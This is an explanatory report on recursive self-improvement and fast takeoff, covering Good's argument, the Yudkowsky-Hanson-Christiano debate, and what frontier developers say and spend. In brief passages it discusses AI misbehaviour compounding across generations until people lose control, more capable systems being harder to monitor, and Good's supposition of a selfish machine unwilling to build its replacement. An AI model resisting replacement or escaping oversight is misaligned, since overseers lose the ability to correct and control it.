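# Recursive self-improvement of AI: whether frontier developers plan around it and whether to expect a fast takeoff

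## What are recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then repeat the process and do it better. "Full" RSI runs without people. RSI might speed up AI progress, because each improvement to the AI systems doing the research would make them better at producing the next ones. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Takeoff is a broader term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, however long that takes.

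For most of the idea's history, mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists discussed it, but people at the companies that build AI now do too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers.

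### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good put forward a first version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined engineers starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. With a far larger budget, they could build one with the potential of a human baby, and with a little more money, one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might level off well below that of gifted people, but he thought this unlikely.

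The version that people quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument is short enough to set out in steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses people.
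3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and the improvement would continue through many rounds.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

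Few people dispute that designing machines takes intellect. The third step is more open to doubt, since a machine could be a better engineer than any human and still be unable to design its own successor. The argument depends even more on the fourth step, which Good left unstated. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, describes each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. This requires that a gain in a designer's intelligence produce a comparable gain in the intelligence of what it designs, an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, successive generations might improve by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, and the total gain would never get much past 20%.

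Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has been the best-known advocate of the explosive view, illustrated the same point with a nuclear reactor in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced on average 1.0006 new ones. Because that number was above 1, the reaction grew by itself. It doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as a simple case to start from and said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example separates two quantities that Good's argument does not distinguish: how much each round of improvement yields for the next, and how long a round takes.

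Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for the yield from self-improvement. If each further gain in performance takes exponentially more thought, self-improvement fizzles. If returns stay near the break-even point, as they roughly have in the world economy, AI adds to growth gradually. If returns are well above that point and the rounds are short, self-improvement becomes explosive. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the explosive case, arguing that it rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions". Economists and AI researchers now use a number, r, for the returns to research effort. The break-even point is r = 1, above which progress accelerates after full automation.

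### What an AI system would have to automate

Yudkowsky's early writing on the subject centred on a "seed AI", a program that could learn new facts and also understand and rewrite its own architecture. A large language model's abilities, however, reside in billions of numerical settings, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. The code around them is comparatively small, and rewriting it does not by itself make the existing model more capable. The usual way to get a much better model is to train a new one, so recursive self-improvement depends on the ordinary work of a research laboratory. Good partly anticipated this. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and might design its own replacement. If it were selfish and did not want to do so, he added, its makers could let it enlarge itself instead.

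To make a model, researchers first collect and filter text, code and other material. They test changes to the network or the training method on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones, because testing every idea at full size would cost too much. In pretraining, the longest single step, the network then learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of examples. Chan and colleagues say current training runs last three months or more.

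A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training makes it useful. The model learns from examples of good answers and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from its own attempts. It produces many solutions, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers then evaluate what the model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe to use, and they use the results in the next round of experiments.

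"AI research" therefore covers very different jobs. An engineer who makes a training program run 5% faster can confirm the gain the same afternoon. A research lead deciding which of six ideas deserves a month of scarce computing power has no such test and relies on what researchers call taste. AI R&D automation means the share of this work that AI systems do instead of people, and a developer can have automated much of its programming while having barely started to automate decisions about which ideas to pursue.

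AI can take part in AI research to three degrees. At the lowest, a researcher decides what to do and the AI helps by writing code or looking for errors, so the researcher's pace still limits progress. At a higher degree, AI systems carry out whole pieces of research while people set the direction and judge the results. In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems choose the research, run it and build their successor without human involvement.

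Developers' use of AI is now somewhere between assistance and supervised research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures: in March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. They think AI could do most AI research within a few years, and they take seriously the chance that it could do all of it.

The more of the work AI does, the stronger the feedback loop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives imperceptibly sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, the same 10% would make the whole company almost 10% more productive. Bostrom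 uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mostly from its own efforts. Crossover can happen while people are still in charge, well before full RSI.

### Software and chips

AI systems improve through better software or through more and better chips. Software here means everything except the hardware: data, algorithms, code and how a laboratory organises its experiments. Either route can form a feedback loop, because AI can help design both training methods and chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the hardware route into chip technology (better designs) and chip production (more factories).

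The software loop can run faster because nothing has to be manufactured. Researchers can use a more capable model to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to pass through a factory first, and new factories take years to build. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI researcher, or run each copy faster. Software work is mostly digital too, and Forethought expects it to be the first of the three loops that AI automates, with chip production last.

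The software loop has its own delays, most obviously a three-month training run. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues do not know how far this approach can go.

A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. This version leaves the least time to react, but it is also the most demanding, because software gains alone must drive it. If those gains fall short, Forethought argues, an explosion might still come from better software and better chip designs together, or from those two plus automated factories, though the more of these it required, the slower it would be.

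### How fast is "fast"?

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines slow takeoff in terms of world output, which statisticians could in principle measure. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test is whether the world passes through an intermediate period of very rapid growth or jumps straight to the extreme. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an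 upheaval without precedent in modern economic life. Past growth has mostly followed the smoother pattern. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found only two periods, both ending by 3000 BC, in which world output seems to have doubled without first doubling over a span four times as long.

The same takeoff can be classified differently under these definitions. If AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman in eight months, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be fast or slow by Christiano's, depending on how the economy had grown beforehand. Economic output may also be a poor measure of danger, because an AI system could gain decisive military or political power while regulation and the time needed to build things kept growth close to its old path. For planning, the most important distinction is between months and years, since laws and safety research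 rarely get far in months. By that convention, a takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades.

### The older dispute

The argument over takeoff speed took its familiar shape in a long 2008 exchange of blog posts between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the most compact statement of his case, compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes returns compound instead of growing in a straight line. He argued that an AI that improves its own ability to improve should either run out of gains quickly or "go FOOM". He thought a gentle acceleration at a pace convenient for humans would require an implausibly well-tuned law of diminishing returns.

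The compounding equation does not establish this, since its growth rate can take any value, including a low one. When readers objected, Yudkowsky answered that takeoff could happen at a very wide range of speeds, and that only a narrow band of them would seem gradual to people. That is a judgement about likelihood, and he conceded that mathematics could not predict how a takeoff would go.

He also expected a jump because humans share most of their biology with chimpanzees yet vastly outperform them, which he took as a hint of a threshold in general intelligence. An AI might also gain thousands of times more hardware within minutes by renting or seizing computers, whereas the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. He expected the main jump to come once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

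Hanson mainly doubted that the jump would be local, meaning confined to one project. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario he rejects: one AI system and a small team, with resources "tiny on a global scale", find a major innovation in software architecture and race ahead of everyone else. Hanson regards intelligence as a large collection of separate skills that each need their own improvements. Thousands of firms work on those improvements and sell them to one another, so he could not see how one project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He has still predicted rapid growth, with a machine economy that doubles in between a month and a year, but with the growth spread widely and arriving in continuous steps.

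Much of Hanson's picture assumed that the first human-level machines would be copies of scanned brains, so it became less relevant as machine learning pulled ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later debate, describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side. His argument doesn't depend on brain scans. He argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that is nearly as useful. Weaker systems will therefore have already sped up the economy and AI research by the time very strong ones arrive.

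Yudkowsky disputed the second half of this in a written discussion with Christiano (2021). He argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed. The two also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies. Christiano thought that evolution had never been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so we can infer little from humans' sudden lead about engineers who aim at usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky believed the lead showed that a small change of design can open up many abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming at.

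Events inside the laboratories have so far gone more as Christiano described. Weaker systems proved useful for AI research before any system could do it alone, and by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. Yudkowsky's prediction about the later stages is still untested. Hanson's objection to the small team is somewhat weaker now, because the projects are companies with large research staffs and large stocks of chips.

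### Three separate claims

Discussions of RSI often conflate three claims: that AI developers aim to automate AI research, that they will succeed soon, and that success would cause a fast takeoff. Each needs its own evidence. A company's published goals and spending are evidence of what it is aiming for, but companies often miss their goals. Whether success is near depends on which research tasks AI systems can do today and how quickly that range is widening. Neither kind of evidence settles whether a fast takeoff would follow. That depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and on whether chips, data or long training runs limit the pace of research. Even if a developer handed its entire research programme over to AI next year, progress could continue at its present rate.

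## What do the leading AI developers say they are building, and by when?

OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer with public deadlines for automating its own research. Its first goal was an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it says it now has. Its next is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic has no such deadline, though it already hands much of its development work to its Claude models and thinks full recursive self-improvement could come soon. Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the leading Chinese developers have made fewer and vaguer statements. None of these companies has clearly predicted that a fast takeoff will follow.

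| Developer | Does it aim to automate AI research? | By a date? | Does it predict a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as a top priority | Yes: September 2026 for the intern, March 2028 for the researcher | No, but its chief scientist expects large jumps in capability within a few years |
| Anthropic | It already automates much of the work, but does not call full RSI a goal | No company date; one co-founder puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60% | No, but it describes very fast progress as possible |
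| Google DeepMind | No stated goal comparable to OpenAI's | No | No firm prediction |
| Meta | No clear company goal | No | No firm prediction |
| SpaceXAI | No clear company goal | No | Elon Musk says the "Singularity" has begun, but gives no speed |
| Leading Chinese developers | Press coverage describes a race to catch up | No | No firm prediction |

### OpenAI's two deadlines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the company had made such a researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. It was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, pictured the result as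 "a whole research lab in a data center".

OpenAI defined the intern in its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. A researcher might, for example, ask it to try two training methods on a small model and report which one makes the model learn faster. The researcher makes the hardest judgements before the intern starts, by choosing the question and working out what a useful answer would look like.

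In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It does not seem to have weakened the definition to do so, because Heaven had given the same standard of a few days' work in March. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The tasks in the definition are much longer, so a researcher who assigns one to the system should probably expect to step in.

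The 2028 goal is less clear, as descriptions differ on how independently the system would work. OpenAI wants an AI researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. An April instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the target as a "fully autonomous AI researcher".

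A fully autonomous researcher would come close to full RSI, but if people still supervised the work and could overrule the system's choices, OpenAI would have automated most of its research without reaching that point. OpenAI specified a task length for the intern, but its September post contains no such test for the researcher, so people could easily disagree in March 2028 about whether OpenAI has built it.

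OpenAI openly presents its measurements of agents as a record of progress "toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and it wants the law to require it and other companies to track that progress publicly. Its reasons for going ahead include cheaper advanced AI and better defences against dangerous systems. An automated AI researcher could also do safety research, which might help with the alignment problem that automation makes more urgent.

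But OpenAI also writes that these reasons do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. It says it does "not yet know how" to reach full RSI safely with aligned systems. It cannot assume that safety research will keep pace, and more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already described RSI as potentially dangerous in December 2025, at least if researchers did not share what they learned.

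OpenAI has set a date for building an automated researcher, but not for working out how to take the next step safely. It says it would slow or stop development if it found the risk unacceptable. If the safety work is late, the company will either miss its deadline or build the researcher before it knows how to keep the rest of the process safe.

### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants to pursue RSI

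In *An Alien Mind* (2026), a personal essay published the same day as the company's post, Pachocki writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that AI could keep progressing at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He thinks that over the next few years, new systems will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones and increasingly drive their own development. The essay does not include the internal results, so outside readers cannot check this part of the argument.

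Around 2017, OpenAI saw that several of its projects kept improving as it gave them more computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, and concentrated on the few research directions that could make use of it. Pachocki regards most new algorithms since then as discoveries made along that path. He calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". A developer with more chips could run more AI researchers on them as well as train larger models. He also expects AI to improve the chips themselves, which would add the slower hardware loop to the software one.

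Pachocki's main reason for steering OpenAI towards RSI is competitive. He believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research, and he says the company pursued scaling for the same reason. This argument depends on rivals automating their research, because otherwise OpenAI could hold its position without doing so. Pachocki writes that he is not recommending a great acceleration of deep learning research as the right choice for the research community.

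His second argument is about defence. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks only powerful, aligned AI will be able to protect against hostile or runaway agents. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds it circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

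The charge is only partly fair, because an attacker may use another company's model, and OpenAI cannot remove that threat by halting its own development. However, the argument for defensive AI would justify building new generations indefinitely, since each one also shows attackers what is possible. Pachocki seems aware of this, because he warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

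According to the essay, OpenAI puts RSI and automated alignment research ahead of making its models better at mathematical research, which Pachocki believes it could do if it concentrated on that. Of the company's three "north stars", he considers one by far the most urgent: to build an automated researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways for people to stay part of the improvement loop. The other two concern spreading the benefits of AI, through science and economic growth and through a personal AI for everyone.

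None of this is a forecast of a fast takeoff. Pachocki expects machine intelligence to rise rapidly, but he also expects progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are that they can monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI writes in its post that the supply of computing power and the research tasks that prove hardest to automate could also slow progress.

Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). People use "singularity" for a period in which AI transforms the world too quickly for anyone to foresee the result. The remark doesn't indicate whether the next stage will take months or decades, so it doesn't help much in deciding between a fast takeoff and a slow one.

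### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic published its fullest statement, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark write that Anthropic has not reached full RSI and that RSI is "not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay's timeline runs from the company's early days, when people wrote all the code, through today's autonomous agents, and ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?".

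The authors then describe three ways in which things could go.

In the first scenario, the trend stalls. Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve and later flatten. More data and computing power might not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models. Chip production and electricity supply could also limit progress. Even then, Favaro and Clark expect large changes as existing AI spreads, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

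They include this future "for completeness" but do not think it is likely, because every capability they can measure has followed the same rising curve, and they have not yet seen it bend. That is some evidence against a stall in the very near future, but weaker evidence about later years, because the lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. They suspect research judgement might be the exception, but it is also one of the hardest skills to measure.

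In the second future, AI does most of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge results, and the gains compound. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading toward this future. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. But when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall pace, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This is already happening at Anthropic, where engineers and models produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

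If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly, the same staff can complete at most 20 times as many projects, because each project still needs that 5% of human time. According to the essay, setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the share left to people would have to fall to 1%. For them to do the work of 100,000, it would have to fall to 0.1%. The larger figures are therefore possible only if AI also takes over much of the judging and choosing, which brings the second future close to the third.

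In the third, AI systems become capable of full RSI and start building their successors. The speed of AI progress would then depend on the available computing power and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. People would move into checking and oversight. Favaro and Clark call this plausible but do not estimate how fast progress would be.

They are least certain what would happen to alignment. The models might be good enough researchers to solve problems that people have not, or wise enough to stop if they could not. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. They also doubt that the rest of society would change as fast as AI research. However intelligent AI became, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and elections would still be held on schedule. On this account,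 takeoff could be fast when measured by AI capabilities but much slower when measured by economic output, the measure Christiano used.

Humans still decide which problems to work on, and one could object that this is the part that counts. Favaro and Clark reply that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. They argue that even if it never acquires research taste, each researcher will be able to direct far more work than before. They add that AI may eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain jokes.

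The first half of this reply is stronger. If most progress is incremental, AI without taste could still speed it up considerably, which is enough for the second future. The third future requires AI to acquire taste, and the paper itself describes the early evidence of improvement in AI's taste as narrow.

### Dates from Anthropic's co-founders

Some of Anthropic's leaders have given dates that are missing from its essay. In May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to an instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) published that month. OpenAI's target is for the same year, but Clark was making a forecast rather than a promise, and about something more demanding. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, whereas a model that fully trained its successor would do the whole job.

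Axios reported in April that an Anthropic co-founder expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively, and regards that step as "the ultimate risk". The co-founder treats full RSI as something people would have to permit, which fits the essay's claim that RSI is not inevitable. It is less clear who would decide. If several companies reach that point at about the same time, one company's refusal would not stop the others.

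Anthropic's statements have become more urgent. By August it was saying that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios. In its November filing for a stock market listing, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

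Some people claim that RSI has already arrived. In Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls it "a present phenomenon" in the broadest sense of the term. His view does not really conflict with the essay's. If RSI includes any use of AI to improve AI, it is under way wherever engineers use a model to write training code, but full RSI has not happened.

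### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has talked more about results than plans. Transformer reports that one Google DeepMind model made its own training more efficient, and also cites OpenAI's statement that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. Both are examples of AI contributing to AI development, but each shows at most one cycle of self-improvement, with people choosing what to improve. Google DeepMind appears to have set no public deadlines like OpenAI's.

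The most direct comment at Meta is a warning from its researchers, who called self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind" in a paper that Clark discusses in his newsletter, Import AI. The paper does not set company policy, so it doesn't show that Meta has decided against automating its research. Meta has not given a date for that automation.

Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has been saying since January 2026 that the singularity is here. In late July he repeated the claim and added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", Axios reported. These are judgements about how far AI has come, and they include no goal for automating SpaceXAI's research. The company does not seem to have published one.

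*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI, and covers companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax. None of the three is known to have set a deadline like OpenAI's, and a newspaper's description of a race is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than a target the company states itself.

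### Startups

Several new companies exist mainly to pursue RSI. The most prominent, Recursive, announced its plans in May 2026 after raising $650 million, and presented RSI to investors as "the fastest path to superintelligence", according to *Recursive emerges from stealth with $650M for self-improving AI* (2026). Its website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists three others: Ricursive Intelligence (the spelling is deliberate), Mirendil and Discovery Loop. These companies make the first of the three claims, that they aim to automate AI research, more plainly than any large developer. Their statements are less useful as evidence for the other two, because a startup raising money has an incentive to call its own route the fastest and can do so without committing to a date or showing that progress would keep accelerating.

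### Accounts from outside the companies

Most of what the public knows about these plans comes from the companies themselves. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 14 October, covers one attempt to go beyond their statements, a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

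Some former employees describe the contradiction more harshly. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon attributes to Anthropic a goal that the company's own essay treats as a possible outcome. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because a company that gives each new model a larger share of the work of building the next one is moving towards RSI, whether or not RSI is its target.

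Outside observers disagree more about how far along the companies are. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that America's main laboratories had begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. He expected each to have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers soon, nearly all of them AI systems. In *Der Spiegel* in July 2026, an expert named Yang said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that cannot tell whether its latest change was an improvement may stop improving after the first round, however many copies are running.

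## Do the developers' spending and conduct match what they say?

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be preparing for recursive self-improvement. They spend heavily on AI research and increasingly use their own models to do it. But neither behaves as though it were counting on a fast takeoff within two years. Both use much of their computing power to serve customers. Anthropic has signed contracts that last up to 20 years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, limits its purchases so that it could survive slower growth.

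A company that was sure of a fast takeoff by 2028 would put as much computing power (compute) as it could into research, even if customers had to wait. It would keep its best models for its own researchers and care little about its revenue in 2032. A company that expected steady progress would do the opposite.

| Conduct | If it counts on a fast takeoff by 2028 | If it expects steady progress | What the companies do |
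|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing compute | Gives research a growing share | Gives customers a growing share | Research and training took over half in 2025, but OpenAI's share may be falling |
| Strongest models | Keeps them inside | Sells them soon | They mostly sell them, sometimes after a delay |
| Data centres | Buys all it can now | Spreads purchases over many years | Anthropic does some of both |
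| Later revenue | Ignores it | Plans around it | Anthropic plans around it |

### How the companies divide their compute

The research group Epoch AI used press reports to estimate OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training models, $1 billion on research compute (a cost spread over several years) and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Research and training therefore took about two-thirds of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates a share of about 60%, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

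OpenAI spent most of its research and training money on experiments and only a small part on the final runs that produced the models it released. Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets. Experiments are expensive for anyone who develops models, so OpenAI could have spent its money this way whether or not it expected to automate research.

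A rise in the share of compute spending that goes to research would be better evidence of a bet on RSI, but OpenAI's share seems to have fallen. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, with a little over half going to research and training. These figures come from separate estimates, one of them a projection, so the share may not have fallen.

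These figures also predate the surge in OpenAI's use of agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. At $600 a day, 5,000 researchers would spend $750 million over a year of 250 working days, or 1.5% of OpenAI's compute budget. The true share could be much higher, because some researchers spend far more than the median and the agents also launch experiments. Still, the agents' direct cost was probably a small part of OpenAI's budget in August, though the median researcher's spending had quadrupled in two months.

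### Long contracts and rented chips

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took the figure from the November amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, $417 billion of these deals start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion pays for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

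The size of these commitments says little about whether Anthropic expects a fast takeoff, because it would need more chips whether it planned to run automated researchers or serve more customers. The dates are slightly better evidence, since a company that expected a fast takeoff by 2028 would have less reason to reserve capacity for 2031. But data centres take years to build and their owners want long contracts to finance them, so Anthropic may have had little choice about the dates.

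Anthropic has also paid extra to get chips quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Customer demand could explain the hurry. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and Epoch AI attributes the company's search for compute to growing demand.

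The sellers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with a confident bet on fast takeoff. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. If Musk or Google's leaders believed that automated research would soon give the developer with the most chips a decisive lead, they would have strong reasons not to rent theirs to a leading rival. Google would share in Anthropic's success as an investor, but it would still be helping a competitor gain that lead first.

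### Why Amodei limits Anthropic's purchases

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the obvious objection to Amodei in a part of their interview headed "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

Amodei's answer depends on the delay between ordering compute and using it. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so Anthropic has to guess its future revenue before it buys. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion in 2025. At that pace it would reach $100 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, which could in theory support about $1 trillion a year of compute. But if Anthropic committed to that much and revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would have $250 billion in 2027 and could not pay. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying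 that even with $800 billion in revenue, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save the company. He would rather risk having too little compute than too much.

He had given a more exact rule some months earlier. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic wants to buy only as much compute as it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, meaning one worse than about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers possible. According to The Decoder, Amodei also said in the February interview that years could pass between a breakthrough and the revenue from it.

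Amodei can therefore limit purchases and still expect powerful AI soon. Someone who thought a fast takeoff 70% likely could sensibly refuse a bet that would bankrupt the company in the other 30% of cases. Because the rule limits purchases to what the company could survive in slow scenarios, even if he thinks they are unlikely, it is better evidence of his fear of bankruptcy than of the future he considers most probable. It does show that he isn't certain enough of a fast takeoff to treat revenue as irrelevant.

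The $895.4 billion total is spread over many years, at an average of about $45 billion a year, so it is weaker evidence of a change of mind than its size suggests. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, and the commitments seem to have grown along with revenue. This comparison is rough because some years will cost much more than the average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. A company convinced that the next two years would be decisive would try to spend that money faster, unless it could not find enough chips to buy.

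Because of this caution, Anthropic had to rent expensive compute at short notice. Forlini reports that the company earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and told investors that it wants to improve this ratio. Experiments bring in no immediate revenue, so a company preparing only for takeoff would spend more on them and let the ratio fall.

### Who gets the strongest models

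If a developer expected its best model to speed up AI research dramatically, selling access would help its rivals catch up. OpenAI seems to have sold access quickly. Willison guesses that its researchers' spending rose sharply in late July because they had just got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released the model by 6 September, when he wrote, so if he is right, staff had it for at most about six weeks before customers did. That would leave time for testing and give the company a modest head start.

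In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A company that wanted to keep a research advantage would have done the same, so the decision is consistent with either motive.

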